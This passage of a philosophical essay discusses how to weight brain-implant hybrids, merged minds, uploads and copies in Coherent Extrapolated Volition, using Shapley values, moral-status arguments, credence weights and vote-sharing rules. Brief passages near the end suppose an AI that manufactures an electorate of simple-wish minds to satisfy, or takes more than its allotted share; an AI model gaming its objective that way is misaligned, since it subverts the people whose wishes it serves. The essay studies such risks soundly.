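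UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a case closer to joint work. Four participants wore caps that recorded their brain signals, while an AI with a camera inferred what they were trying to do and helped them do it. One participant, who was paralysed from the waist down, moved four blocks with a robotic arm in about six and a half minutes. He could not finish the task without the AI, which needed his brain signals to infer what he wanted.

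Case B raises the same issue for decisions. Suppose the person is deciding whether to support a plan to settle another planet. The person's values come from the brain, the implant predicts the plan's consequences, and neither could reach a decision alone.

Counting operations gives the brain 60% of the credit, since the implant performs the other 40%. But an operation is not a natural unit, so the brain's share depends on how efficient the implant is. If the brain takes 60 steps and the implant 40, replacing the implant with one that needs 80 steps to make the same predictions lowers the brain's share to 43% without changing anything the person thinks or wants.

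A part's activity is also a poor guide to its effect. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a small artificial neural network to predict a chaotic series of numbers. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, but the unit contributed a great deal to the output because later operations transformed its signal. Something similar may be true of whole brain regions. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet totally blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. An implant that took over this visual processing could perform a large share of the brain's operations without affecting many of the person's wishes.

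A second measure removes each part in turn and records what is lost. If a decision requires both the brain and the implant, removing either one prevents it, so each gets 100% of the credit. If either could have made the decision alone, both get zero, because removing one leaves the other able to make it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that removing parts one at a time can mislead even in a tiny system. They evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they tested combinations of removals, neuron 0 was the most influential.

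To combine those results they used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a joint gain. It averages what each part adds over all the orders in which one could add the parts. Case B has two orders. If the brain comes first, it adds nothing by itself, and the implant then adds the whole decision. If the implant comes first, the brain adds the whole decision. Each part therefore averages 50%. If v stands for how well a set of parts performs, and v of no parts is 0, the brain's share is

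½v(brain) + ½[v(brain and implant) − v(implant)].

The shares can be unequal. If the brain alone could make 70% of the person's decisions, the implant alone could make none, and together they could make all of them, the brain's share would be ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 1 = 0.85.

Shapley values add up to the whole result, treat interchangeable parts alike, give nothing to a part that never makes a difference, and add up consistently across tasks. According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), no other method satisfies all four of these axioms. Researchers already use Shapley values to study brains. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses them to divide responsibility for movement among 150 brain areas and one region representing the rest of the brain. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) uses them to estimate how much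 each brain region contributed to a decoder that read the person's brain signals. The same calculation could divide credit between a brain and a machine, though neither study does this.

The brain's share of the credit depends on how one divides the system into parts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show the same effect for payments to people who supply training data for AI. Two suppliers whose data are useful only together each get half. If one of them registers under two names, and the data under both are needed, each of the three names gets a third, so that supplier gets two thirds. By the same arithmetic, a brain counted as one part would get a third of the credit if the implant had two indispensable chips. Dividing the brain into the stroke study's 151 regions would give it more than 99%, if all were indispensable and the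 implant counted as one part.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group items that evidence shows belong together, then calculate shares for the groups. The obvious groups in a hybrid are the brain and the implant, so the brain's share returns to 50%. But any indispensable device then gets half the credit, however little it does. A person who would lose consciousness without a heart pacemaker would have a weight of 0.5. Excluding pacemakers requires a definition of thinking, and people will disagree about that definition, as they would about how much speed and emotion matter.

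They would also have to agree on which of the parts' contributions to count. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 conversations in which people worked with AI models on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Depending on the type of task, people did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, while the models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. The person would therefore get most of the say if weights were based on shaping goals, but almost none if they were based on carrying them out.

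Since CEV is about what people want, how much each part shapes goals seems the better measure. By that standard, an implant that only works out how to achieve its user's ends should not reduce the user's weight. But ends and means are hard to separate. The models contributed more as goals became more specific, and they often influenced people indirectly, for example by producing a draft that prompted a new request. People also misjudged their own part. When Kim and colleagues showed 10 participants an analysis of their conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Hybrids might be no better at telling which of their wishes began in the implant.

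It may not matter where a wish began. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that tracing contributions cannot show whether anyone understands a judgment, endorses it and will answer for it. An academic reviewer can legitimately adopt an AI-written criticism after assessing it independently and becoming able to defend it. Similarly, a wish that started in an implant might become the person's own if they would keep it after reflection, which is close to how CEV defines a volition. But the implant would take part in that reflection too. The AI could compare extrapolations of the person with and without the device, but removing 40% of someone's thinking might only show how brain damage would affect them.

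### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial neurons that behave identically, until all of them are artificial. The person thinks, feels and wants the same things throughout. Suppose also that the person can think only if at least 90% of their neurons, biological or artificial, are working. The table compares the person's weight under each measure of cognitive share with their weight under similarity of mind, using the person before the surgery as the reference human.

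| Neurons replaced | Counting operations | Removing the biological part | Shapley value | Similarity of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When weight is set by counting operations, each replaced neuron lowers it by a tiny amount. Under the Shapley value, a being loses half a vote just after 10% of its neurons have been replaced and the other half when the figure reaches 90%. Replacing a single neuron at either point therefore removes half a vote. Fractional weights were attractive partly because they seemed to avoid such sharp boundaries.

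The evidential argument supports no discount here. The person's wishes are the same as they would have been without the surgery, so they give the AI just as much evidence about what humans want. Defending a lower weight would require holding that biological tissue matters for its own sake. On that view, if the surgery repaired stroke damage, the patient could lose voting weight because the treatment worked.

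### Equal moral status and an equal say

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) argues that if a mind's material makes no difference to its functioning or consciousness, favouring carbon-based minds over silicon-based ones is objectionable for the same reasons as racism.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) develop this into two principles in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. *Substrate non-discrimination* holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. *Ontogeny non-discrimination* holds that such beings have the same status even if they came into existence in different ways. They point out that people already accept the second principle for humans, since even those who oppose human cloning generally agree that a cloned child would have the same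 moral status as any other child.

The substrate principle counts against giving the person with artificial neurons a lower weight. The reasoning behind the ontogeny principle counts against treating a fast thinker with an implant differently from someone born with an identical mind. Neither principle rules out a discount for minds that work differently, so they count against a discount in case B only if the implant leaves the person's functioning and experience within the human range.

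A defender of lower weights can reply that a being's moral status does not determine how much say it should have in humanity's volition. A foreign visitor has the same moral status as a citizen but cannot vote in national elections. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two beings with the same moral status may still deserve different treatment. Their example is limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. They add that the two principles might need limits to secure a social framework that most people can accept.

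This reply shows that a discount is compatible with the principles but gives no reason for one. The restriction on copies is meant to stop people from manufacturing votes, which a person gaining one implant does not do. The comparison with foreign visitors also gives little support for a discount, because the visitor can vote elsewhere and the person in case B is already a member of human society. Shulman and Bostrom make the related point that a policy of favouring beings who are close to us would not exclude digital minds who worked as advisers or assistants, since we might have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

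### Weights above 1

If a mind's abilities matter more than its material, a more capable mind might deserve more weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues for degrees of moral status in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Kagan argues that the features that give a being moral standing, such as agency, come in degrees, and that without some special explanation, we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more.

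Kagan normally ranks individuals by species but makes exceptions for unusual ones. If a supervitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry and made plans for the summer, Kagan would give the dog the same status as us. An upload with ordinary human abilities would presumably have full status too. Kagan also accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable.

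The argument also implies that ordinary adults differ slightly in status. Kagan thinks these differences are small enough to ignore, but he has a further answer for people who find them troubling. Moral rules have to suit the people who use them, and people cannot reliably sort one another into many grades. The best rules would probably have about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one, and perhaps a few more if we met superior beings. A person with a mild enhancement would stay on the same level as ordinary adults.

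Kagan designed this answer for human beings, whose knowledge and motivation are limited. An AI that could model everyone's mind in detail might apply billions of grades accurately, and the small differences among unmodified people would then matter again. People might still refuse to accept so many grades, but equality among ordinary adults would then depend on what people were willing to tolerate.

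Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a *super-patient*, which has superhuman moral status, from a *super-beneficiary*, which gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. In the weighted sum Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), if the uᵢ measure well-being, a super-beneficiary has large values of uᵢ, while a super-patient has a wᵢ above 1. A being could be both. If a hybrid felt everything twice as strongly and had twice the moral status, its interests would count four times as much. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention an alternative view, in which moral status doesn't come in degrees and some beings simply have more at stake. This view would count the difference only once.

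Large weights could leave unmodified humans with little influence. A million super-patients with a weight of 10,000 each would have more total weight than eight billion people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest both groups might still do well under a compromise. Giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans would be almost as good for total welfare as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that this split could be at least 90% as desirable from an ordinary human perspective as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. A weighted bargain could produce this split, but a weighted sum might give humans nothing.

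The distinction between moral status and voting weight is also a problem for weights above 1. If full moral status does not guarantee a full vote, higher status does not guarantee extra votes. A super-patient might have a very strong claim to good treatment even if its wishes are no better evidence of what humanity wants than anyone else's.

*After Alignment*, by Dearnaley and Herd, discusses a milder way to give large minds more weight, which Dearnaley devised for a series of science fiction novels and later abandoned. For several years Dearnaley assumed that AIs would have more moral weight and more votes than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence. Dearnaley measured intelligence roughly by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

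A logarithm grows slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a human mind has 10¹⁴ parameters. A mind a thousand times as large would have 10¹⁷ and a weight of 17/14, or about 1.2. Even a mind a billion times as large would get only about 1.6. But these weights depend on the unit of measurement. If parameters are counted in trillions, the mind with 10¹⁷ parameters gets a weight of 5/2, or 2.5. A large mind might also gain votes by splitting itself up.

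Dearnaley dropped the idea after concluding that fully aligned AIs, which want only what is good for humans, would not want votes or have much use for them. That reason does not apply to hybrids or uploads, who have wishes of their own. Dearnaley thinks uploads would want and deserve votes, but proposes one vote per original human body, however many copies there are.

### The weights in cases A to D

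The table assumes that both the brain and the implant are indispensable in case B, that the implant has doubled the person's speed of thought, and that the connection between the brains in case C does no thinking. The similarity rule measures in doublings, with t set to 2, and the logarithmic rule uses an invented figure of 10¹⁴ parameters for a human mind.

| Measure | A: unmodified human | B: hybrid | C: merged being | D: each copy of the upload |
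|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of mind | 1 for the reference human, less for others | 0.61 | Probably below 1 | 1 |
| Counting operations | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing the biological part | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kagan's levels of status | 1 | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 |
| Logarithm of intelligence | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1 |

The merged being gets a weight of 1 on every measure of biological share because all of its thinking happens in human brains. These measures give the human proportion of one mind, so they cannot show whether two people who merge should keep two votes. Its similarity weight is lower if the features compared include having the memories of only one life. Under the logarithmic rule, its weight is 1.02, barely half of the two people's combined weight before they merged.

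The biological measures give the upload 0, and the others give each copy 1, for a total of 2. The similarity figure assumes that the upload resembles the reference human and runs at ordinary speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. That speedup is about ten doublings, so moving the same mind to a faster computer would reduce its weight from 1 to less than 0.01. But extrapolation already gives everyone more time to think, so the faster computer might not change what the upload would finally want.

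## Weighting by the probability that a being counts as human

The upload in case D gets a weight of 0 if counting as human depends on biology and 1 if it depends on how the mind works. Someone who can't choose between these answers could set a being's weight equal to the AI's *credence*, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the being belongs in the extrapolation base. An upload with a 40% chance of belonging would get 0.4 of a vote. A weight chosen this way describes the AI's uncertainty rather than the being's worth, and it could rise to 1 as evidence came in.

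### Unknown, vague and partial membership

Suppose that only beings with biological brains belong in the base. Dora's medical records are lost, and her doctors think she is equally likely to have a biological brain or an artificial replica. Evan's records show that artificial neurons have replaced exactly half of his biological ones. A scan would show whether Dora belongs, but it couldn't settle Evan's case, because his doctors already know what his brain is made of and "biological" has no exact cutoff.

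If people instead belong to the extent that their brains are biological, Evan belongs to degree 0.5, and his membership is neither unknown nor vague.

*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) draws the distinction between Evan's two situations while discussing how many conscious subjects a system contains. The number is *intermediate* if it is a definite fraction, such as exactly 0.3589. It is *indeterminate* if it is neither definitely zero nor definitely one. A case can be intermediate without being indeterminate, or indeterminate without being intermediate.

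Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that gradual change makes in-between cases of consciousness plausible. A fertilised egg develops in tiny steps into a newborn baby. Unless the egg is already conscious or nobody ever is, either a conscious subject appears at one exact moment or there is a stretch of in-between cases. They find the exact moment hard to believe, since even freezing water passes through intermediate states if one looks closely enough.

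A single number can represent either a fraction of a conscious subject or an indeterminate case. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the example of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it widely through the brain. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 gives no conscious subject and one of size 2,000 gives exactly one. A workspace of size 1,500 might then count as 0.5 of a subject, or about 0.58 if the number rises with the logarithm of the size. If the in-between cases are indeterminate, a figure such as 0.9 could instead measure how close a case is to definitely being one subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn that such figures may suggest a precision that doesn't exist, and they find it unclear what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

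None of these figures is a credence. A credence of 0.5 is a belief about something that could turn out either way, so it applies only to Dora. When membership comes in degrees, the AI can be certain that Evan belongs to degree 0.5. It can also be unsure of the degree. If it thinks a being is equally likely to belong fully or to degree 0.4, the average is 0.7, which is a reasonable weight in a sum. But when membership is vague, there is no hidden fact for the AI to be 50% sure of.

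For vague cases, Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the set {0, 1} might be a better representation than a fraction. An AI could apply this by working out the result with the being at a weight of 0 and again at 1, and acting only if the results agree. In the earlier example, two humans each prefer x by 0.2 and a hybrid prefers y by 0.6. Option x wins if the hybrid's weight is 0 and y wins if it is 1, so the AI would not act. That suits CEV, which already calls for inaction where volitions conflict too much. With a fractional weight, y would win above two thirds and x below it, but nothing about a vague case settles which side the weight should fall on. However, if vague cases were common, the AI might rarely act, and inaction favours whoever likes things as they are.

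### Why credences work in a sum

When the doubt is about a fact, as with Dora, and the AI adds up preferences, using credences as weights is exactly right. Let mᵢ be 1 if being i belongs in the base and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the AI's credence that it belongs. The true total for outcome x is Σ mᵢuᵢ(x), which the AI can't calculate because it doesn't know every mᵢ. But the average value of mᵢ, given what the AI believes, is pᵢ × 1 + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = pᵢ. The expected total is therefore

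Σ pᵢuᵢ(x).

Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.7 that the hybrid in the example belongs. The hybrid's preference for y then counts as 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which outweighs the humans' 0.4. If the hybrid belongs, y is better by 0.2, and if it doesn't, x is better by 0.4. On average, choosing y gains 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.42 and 0.4.

The formula holds even if one unknown fact determines whether many beings count as human, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the AI is unsure whether an upload has any feelings or wishes, uᵢ must be the strength its preference would have if it had them. Otherwise the AI would discount the upload twice for the same doubt.

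Dora, who has a 50% chance of belonging, and Evan, who belongs to degree 0.5, get the same weight in this sum. But the AI has a reason to scan Dora, and not Evan, before making an irreversible decision, because only her status is uncertain.

### When a whole class is in doubt

Weighting by probability works less well under majority voting, where it can lead the AI to choose an outcome it believes is probably wrong. Suppose 60 unmodified humans want outcome X, 160 hybrids want outcome Y, and the AI has a credence of 0.4 that hybrids as a class count as human. The hybrids' votes count as 0.4 × 160 = 64, so Y wins by 64 to 60. But there is a 60% chance that only the unmodified humans count, in which case X should have won unanimously.

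This happens because a single unknown decides the membership of all 160 hybrids, so the number who belong is either 0 or 160 and cannot be 64. If each hybrid's membership depended on a separate fact, as it would for 160 patients who, like Dora, had lost their records, the number who belonged would probably be close to 64. Y would then have a true majority about 71% of the time and X about 23%, and they would tie the rest of the time. With separate facts and a hundred times as many humans and hybrids, Y would almost certainly have the majority. But when one unknown decides every hybrid's membership, the chance that X should win stays at 60% however large the population is.

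The weighted count correctly identifies which outcome would satisfy more members on average. If hybrids belong, Y satisfies 100 more members than X, and if they don't, X satisfies 60 more. Y's average lead is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, which is its margin in the weighted count. An AI that wanted to satisfy as many members as possible could therefore defend choosing Y. But under majority rule, a win by 100 counts for no more than a win by 1. An AI that accepts this should choose the outcome most likely to have the majority, which is X. This rule creates another sharp boundary, since the hybrids would lose this vote at a credence of 0.49 and win it at 0.51.

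The weights also go wrong under random dictatorship. When each hybrid has a weight of 0.4, the lottery has a 64/124 (52%) chance of drawing a hybrid. If the AI knew whether the hybrids counted as human, that chance would be either 160/220 (73%) or zero. With a credence of 0.4 that they count, the expected chance is 29%, so the weights nearly double the hybrids' chance of getting Y.

Even the sum relies on a choice between the total and the average. Dividing the total by the number of members can change which outcome comes first, but only when the AI doesn't know that number. If all 220 beings feel equally strongly, the expected total favours Y, but the expected share of members who get what they want is 71% for X and 29% for Y. The total gives extra importance to the possibility that hybrids belong because there would then be more members to satisfy. Anyone who uses credences as weights in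 a sum has to accept that a possibility matters more when it contains more members.

### What Sebo and Moret propose

Much of the philosophical support for counting beings by probability comes from Jeff Sebo, who writes about moral consideration rather than votes. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Sebo compares three principles for treating a being that may be sentient. The incautionary principle permits people to treat it as non-sentient. The precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. The expected value principle multiplies the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the last two more plausible than the first, and concludes that people should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. He argues again in *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022) that caution means treating many beings as having some moral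 standing.

The expected value principle gives a being with a 10% chance of sentience 0.1 of the value it would otherwise have, while the precautionary principle gives it the full value, so only the first yields fractional weights. Sebo does not firmly choose between them. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asks whether an elephant that is 90% likely to matter should get more weight than an ant that is 10% likely to matter, but leaves the question open. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) describes Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* as neutral between the two principles, but with chapter titles that sound precautionary. In *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, Sebo gives the book's first lesson as "If you might matter, we should assume that you do."

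Caution is a weaker guide to votes than to welfare. People can often avoid hurting a being that might be sentient without burdening anyone else much, but giving full votes to billions of beings that might not count as human reduces everybody else's influence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an appeal to caution doesn't by itself determine which error to avoid. A designer might most fear excluding a being that belongs, or letting beings that don't belong take control.

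Sentientist CEV applies Sebo's reasoning to the extrapolation base. In the published paper, Moret uses the probability of sentience only to decide who is included, and gives no one a fractional weight. But Moret has also said that a being's interests should be weighted by the credence that it is sentient, multiplied by how strong those interests would be if it were. This expected value principle would make the weights graded.

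Graded weights could weaken the protection that Sentientist CEV is meant to provide. Moret worries most about suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if humans spread wild animals to other planets or ran simulations full of suffering minds. Under Sentientist CEV, the victims would join the base as soon as they existed, and their overwhelming wish for the suffering to stop would almost certainly prevail. This relies on the victims being very numerous. At a weight of 0.01 each, a trillion simulated minds would have a combined weight of 10 billion, more than all living humans, but a thousand would have a combined weight of only 10 and would depend on human goodwill.

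Moret does not conclude that anyone should definitely build Sentientist CEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering, or an error might make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wants. Opponents might also react so strongly that non-humans end up worse off than under ordinary CEV.

### Very many beings with very small chances

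Including beings with a small chance of mattering gives huge populations a great deal of weight. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If insects have a 10% chance of being one millionth as sentient as humans, their combined weight equals that of 10¹² people, or about 125 times that of eight billion people. Jonathan Birch has proposed that citizens' panels decide which precautions to take for animals that may be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if species had seats in proportion to such weights, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every one representing humans.

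In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo discusses a more extreme version that he calls "Pascal's bugging", in which a vast population of tiny beings takes priority even though each is very unlikely to be sentient. For illustration, 10²⁴ microbes, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient, would have the same combined weight as the insects.

Insects and microbes pose little problem for ordinary CEV, because its base is made up of humans and almost nobody thinks that an ant might be human. Digital minds are harder to dismiss. If a trillion AI systems each had a 1% chance of being human enough, and each were weighted by that chance, together they would count as much as 10 billion people, which is more than everyone alive.

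Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo accepts that some risks are negligible but argues that a one-in-a-thousand chance can still deserve attention, since drunk driving is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is no higher than that. A threshold of one in a thousand would exclude the microbes but not the insects or the trillion AI systems. It could also exclude too much. If there were 10,000 kinds of digital mind, each with an independent one-in-2,000 chance of belonging, all would fall below the threshold, even though five would belong on average and the chance that at least one did would be over 99%.

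Sebo is also willing to accept some of the result. In the same interview, he says people resist it partly because they are self-interested, prefer animals that look like them and have a poor grasp of large numbers. He finds it implausible that a moderately large population of moderately large beings would happen to matter more than every alternative. He still thinks humans have good reasons to put themselves first for now. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list several from his book, including that people know best how to help those near them and must look after themselves to keep helping others. Such reasons are much weaker when a superintelligent AI does the helping. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Sebo's principles require far more radical change than he recommends, but add that a reader who finds the consequences absurd could reject the principles instead.

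Moret addresses the related danger that an AI might create its own electorate. An AI that aimed to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy them. Under Sentientist CEV, the AI acts only on the extrapolated volitions of beings that exist when it decides. In the extrapolation, those beings would foresee that any new minds would join the extrapolation base, and could choose accordingly. This helps with minds the AI might create, but does not change the weight of populations that already exist.

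### Giving seats to views instead of beings

A different approach limits the influence of large populations by giving rival views about membership seats in a parliament. Each view would have seats in proportion to its credence, and its delegates would vote for whatever outcome should win if their view were correct. Philosophers have proposed such parliaments for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but nobody appears to have worked one out for membership of CEV.

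In the example with 60 humans and 160 hybrids, delegates for the view that only humans belong hold 60 of the 100 seats and vote for X. Delegates for the view that hybrids also belong hold the other 40 and vote for Y, because hybrids would be the majority. X wins by 60 to 40, as it should under majority rule. The table compares support for Y under three methods and adds a case with ten times as many hybrids.

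| Method | Support for Y with 160 hybrids | Support for Y with 1,600 hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Count each hybrid as 0.4 of a vote | 52% | 91% |
| Average chance in a lottery among true members | 29% | 39% |
| Parliament of views | 40% | 40% |

A larger number of hybrids would have more votes in the weighted count but no more seats in the parliament. Similarly, if the view that a trillion AI systems belong had a credence of 1%, it would get 1% of the seats, and the AI systems would control only those delegates.

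The limit can also be too strict. If the parliament decides everything by simple majority, a view with 60% of the seats wins every time, and the other 40% have no effect on the outcome. That would be hard to defend if X cut off the power to 1,600 implants and Y only delayed a telescope. A weighted sum would account for how much the hybrids stood to lose. Delegates could achieve something similar by trading votes, giving way on telescopes in return for support on implants. Letting a randomly drawn delegate decide would give Y a 40% chance, but it would leave a 60% chance that the implants lose power.

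Like the simpler rule, the parliament has the problem that somebody must supply the credences. A team of unmodified programmers might put the chance that hybrids belong at 0.4, while a team of hybrids would put it at 0.99. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo argues that societies whose economies depend on using non-humans have a strong incentive to deny that non-humans have minds, so the credences of people in power may well be too low. Moret argues that if people had chosen the extrapolation base many years ago according to what seemed socially acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans.

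A superintelligent AI might form better credences about matters of fact, such as whether uploads are conscious. But whether consciousness is enough for membership depends partly on what people value, and consulting their volitions to decide this is circular in the same way as Yudkowsky's problem of defining wisdom.

### The weights in the four cases

The weights depend entirely on the credences, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.1 that only unmodified humans belong, 0.3 that all living biological humans belong whatever their implants or connections, and 0.6 that every conscious mind that works like a human one belongs. Suppose also that its credence that uploads are conscious is 0.8, whichever view of membership is right. The last column uses the credence that each being is sentient, as Moret's graded version would.

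| Case | Weight by credence of belonging | Weight by credence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| A: unmodified human | 1 | 1 |
| B: hybrid | 0.9 | 1 |
| C: merged being | 0.9 | 1 |
| D: each copy of the upload | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Case B loses a tenth of a vote even though no one disputes the facts about the person. The discount arises entirely because the AI assigns some probability to the view that an implant disqualifies its user from counting as human. If the criterion is sentience, the discount disappears. Case C gets the same weight as Case B if it counts as one being.

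In case D, each copy has a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the two copies have a total of 0.96. They share both sources of doubt, so there is a 48% chance that both belong and a 52% chance that neither does. If one unmodified human opposed them in a weighted vote, the human would win by 1 to 0.96. With a third copy, the uploads would win by 1.44 to 1, although there would still be a 52% chance that none of them belonged. The calculation also assumes that if uploads belong, each copy of a person should have its own vote.

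## Dividing one share per original person among copies and merged minds

Two copies of an upload lost to one unmodified human by 1 to 0.96, but adding a third copy reversed the result. To prevent this, a designer can weight beings by their history, giving each original person one share that passes to their upload and is divided among any copies. Alternatively, the designer can ignore history and count the conscious subjects that exist now. Compared with counting subjects, weighting by history gives more weight to people who merge and less to people who copy themselves, so the two approaches disagree about cases C and D in opposite directions.

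### One share for each original person

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley gives one vote to each original biological individual, because an upload may have no body now but once had one. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote and human rights, and it shares that one vote with any copies it later makes. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the biological person and the upload have to share the vote. This solves a problem with counting only living humans, which would take away a person's vote when their brain failed even if their mind carried on in a device.

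Dearnaley argues that uploads would have ordinary human desires and would resent being second-class citizens, and that people who hoped to upload would campaign for upload rights while still alive. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), which proposes an alternative to CEV, Dearnaley adds that anyone might end up as an upload, for example because of a terminal illness, so it is only fair to count them. Replying to a reader of the earlier post, Dearnaley also argues that advanced societies have to be egalitarian because a few disaffected people could do so much damage. This seems weaker than the fairness argument, since the reader pointed out that uploads who caused trouble could probably just be switched off.

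Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar rule by asking what humans would do if they could reproduce as easily as software. If people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond to cover their children's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would also want to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most voting clones. One way would be to make anyone who creates duplicates share their own voting power with them. They suggest that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans, it may also be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability, since it would restrict copying regardless of what the copier is made of.

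To write this as a formula, let sₚᵢ be the part of original person p's share that being i holds. The being's weight is

wᵢ = Σₚ sₚᵢ,

and the parts of each person's share must add up to 1. The total weight therefore equals the number of original people however they copy themselves, which is why nobody gains votes by splitting.

Dearnaley leaves open how copies should divide their share. Suppose Farah uploads herself and runs as two copies, each with half a vote, and the second copy then duplicates itself. If each copy divides only what it holds, the three have 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If all the copies split Farah's vote equally, each has a third, and the first copy loses a sixth of a vote because the second duplicated itself. Dividing at each branch seems fairer. A stored backup that isn't running should probably get nothing, since otherwise a careful person would lose half their vote by making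 one.

### Merged people and human-made models

Dearnaley expects that copies with small differences could merge again, but gives no rule for merging two different people. The formula suggests adding their shares, since two copies with half a share each should have 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when they become one mind again. If Albert and Bob merged into Albob, Albob would have a weight of 2. If Albert first made a copy and only the copy merged with Bob, the merged mind would have 1.5 and the other Albert 0.5.

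Dividing one share per original person avoids deciding whether Albob is Albert, Bob, both or somebody new. Shares can pass to a successor as property passes to an heir, whatever the right theory of personal identity. The total also stays at 2 while the two brains are joining and after they separate, so no single added connection makes anybody lose a vote.

Dearnaley's 2025 proposal would have AI learn the values that evolution gave humans, and would rely on extrapolation mainly where those values now cause harm, as a love of sugar does. All humans would count roughly equally. Uploads would count too, because evolution shaped their desires, though Dearnaley calls how to count their copies a "thorny social problem". An AI that people built would have no weight, because Dearnaley regards it as a tool, like a beaver's dam. On this reasoning, the implant in case B is also a tool, and its user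 has one share.

In January 2026, a commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* replied that giving equal votes to beings that can copy themselves is unfair, whether they are AIs or human uploads. The commenter suggested that each distinct model humans create could have one share to divide among all its instances and successors, but thought this might be much too generous. Dearnaley agreed that copies of an upload should share one unit of moral weight unless copying is expensive, and asked how anyone could ensure that a superintelligent AI took only its allotted fraction of the universe.

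Giving each model one share would stop a company from gaining votes by running more instances, but the company could still gain them by training a thousand slightly different models unless there was a way to tell a new model from a successor to an old one. The rule would also change the hybrid's weight in case B. If the implant ran one of a million instances of a model, the hybrid would hold one human share plus a millionth of the model's share, for a total weight of 1.000001.

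The same commenter asked about a human emulation that was a new person and had never had a biological body. Under one share per biological original, this mind has a weight of 0, while an upload that works in exactly the same way has a weight of 1. The two differ only in origin, so the rule is hard to reconcile with ontogeny non-discrimination, which Shulman and Bostrom also use as a test. A defender can again reply that having a vote is different from having moral status. But the vote-sharing rule was meant to stop people from manufacturing voters, and that purpose does not justify denying a vote to a mind that is not a copy of anyone.

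### Copies that have lived apart for a century

Sharing one vote seems reasonable for Farah's first two copies on the day she makes them. They want almost the same things, so in a weighted sum, giving each copy half a vote has nearly the same effect as giving Farah one full vote.

Suppose the copies then live apart for a hundred years, until they have no more in common than two sisters. Each still has half a vote, while a child born last year will grow up to have a whole one. Identical twins also come from one original, a fertilised egg, but nobody thinks they should have half a vote each. Dearnaley could answer that the egg was not yet a person when it divided, whereas Farah was already a person when she was copied. That explains why Farah had only one vote to pass on, but not why two people with separate lives should go on sharing it.

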